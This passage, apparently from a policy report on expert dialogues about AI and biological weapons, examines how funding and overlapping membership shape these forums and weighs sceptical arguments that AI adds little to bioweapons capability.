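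Most accounts of what the meetings achieved also come from the people who organised or attended them. One participant in the US–China dialogue in Thailand told DefenseScoop that the dialogue's "biggest kind of contribution" was helping to prevent weapons from behaving in unintended ways. Outsiders can hardly check this claim. But few other people can describe closed meetings, and some organisers do publish unwelcome opinions. Severance and colleagues reported a Munich participant's poor opinion of current screening tools, even though NTI was developing one.

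Agreement among the documents looks stronger than it is because some of the same people and organizations were involved in more than one of them. Sentinel Bio, for example, both paid for NTI's managed access paper and endorsed INHR's recommendations.

Ideas from these forums may spread through people who belong to several groups, as Carter does. Repeated contact among the same scientists was also one of Pugwash's strengths.

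A few philanthropic funders also support much of this work. Open Philanthropy funded the Munich exercise, which Severance and colleagues wrote "would not have been possible" without its support. Founders Pledge funded the dialogue behind INHR's recommendations. Donors deciding which subjects get discussed is a greater danger than a donor dictating a conclusion. Founders Pledge openly advises donors who worry about extreme risks to choose dialogues on those risks. This may be one reason the forums pay more attention to engineered pandemics than to the smaller chemical or biological attacks that Hersman and Nelson think people neglect.

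Foundation money has advantages, though. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue relies on foundations rather than either government, which has helped it continue as official relations improved and worsened. Chinese experts might be reluctant to join a forum funded by the US government, and one funded by AI companies would have less credibility on safeguards. The more practical problem is that if NTI makes the Forum independent, as it planned in 2024, the new organisation could depend on two or three donors whose priorities may change.

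### What if the danger is overstated?

Some specialists think AI matters much less to biological weapons than these forums assume. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues that access to information has never been the main obstacle to making them. A Soviet factory in Kazakhstan received detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon but took five years to produce it. The weapon's designers had to come and work beside the staff, who then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site.

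The factory lacked tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people cannot fully put into words and often learn only by working together. Some of this knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a chatbot mostly provides more written instructions, and that beginners cannot tell when those instructions are wrong. She also points out that designing an agent is only the first stage of making a weapon, and that an effort can fail at any later stage.

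The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives Ouagrham-Gormley's view some support. Participants with AI lost confidence in its usefulness over the weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four computer-based tests for which they had expert results. Ouagrham-Gormley could reply that such tests measure the kind of knowledge she thinks people overrate.

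Both studies used models that are now well out of date. Anthropic's CB-1 verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 weakens the argument that AI cannot help with practical problems, but it does not show that a model can replace an experienced team through every stage of production. Automated laboratories may eventually challenge her view more, because they could do some of the hands-on work that now requires trained people.

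James Lewis (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, he argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they are unpredictable and could infect the attacker. The two sceptics therefore disagree about which part is difficult. Lewis also understates how often people have used these weapons by leaving out Japan's attacks in China during the Second World War and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. The fear of infection might deter a government but not every extremist. The fictional group in the Munich exercise, for example, had apocalyptic aims and expected to survive the pandemic in a remote compound.

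If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the forums should change their priorities but need not close. She wants on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, because even the threat of a visit has led secret programmes to stop work or move equipment. She also wants more help for countries with weak export controls, and wants studies of how working scientists use AI to be done before governments regulate it. On this view, the forums should give less attention to restrictions on design tools and more to state programmes and organised groups. Checks on people who order DNA would mostly still be useful, because they work regardless of how much AI helped the attacker.

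Lewis challenges the forums more directly. He thinks each additional participant makes an agreement less likely, and that involving companies and other non-governmental groups "risks turning negotiations into seminars". This is a reasonable warning against including industry in treaty talks, but most of these forums do not negotiate, so holding a seminar is not a failure for them. Lewis also believes that an agreement requires a shared sense of danger, which the Cuban Missile Crisis created for nuclear weapons. Unofficial dialogue is one of the few ways to develop it without a crisis.

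NTI itself suggested in the subtitle of *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, that "Perception, Not Capability, May Drive AI-Bioweapons Risks". A group might attempt an attack because it wrongly thinks AI has made one easy, or a government might start a weapons programme because it suspects a rival of using AI for the same purpose. Talks between experts could help correct such mistakes even if the sceptics are right about the science. But alarming public statements could spread the same mistaken beliefs, so the forums also need to describe the danger carefully.
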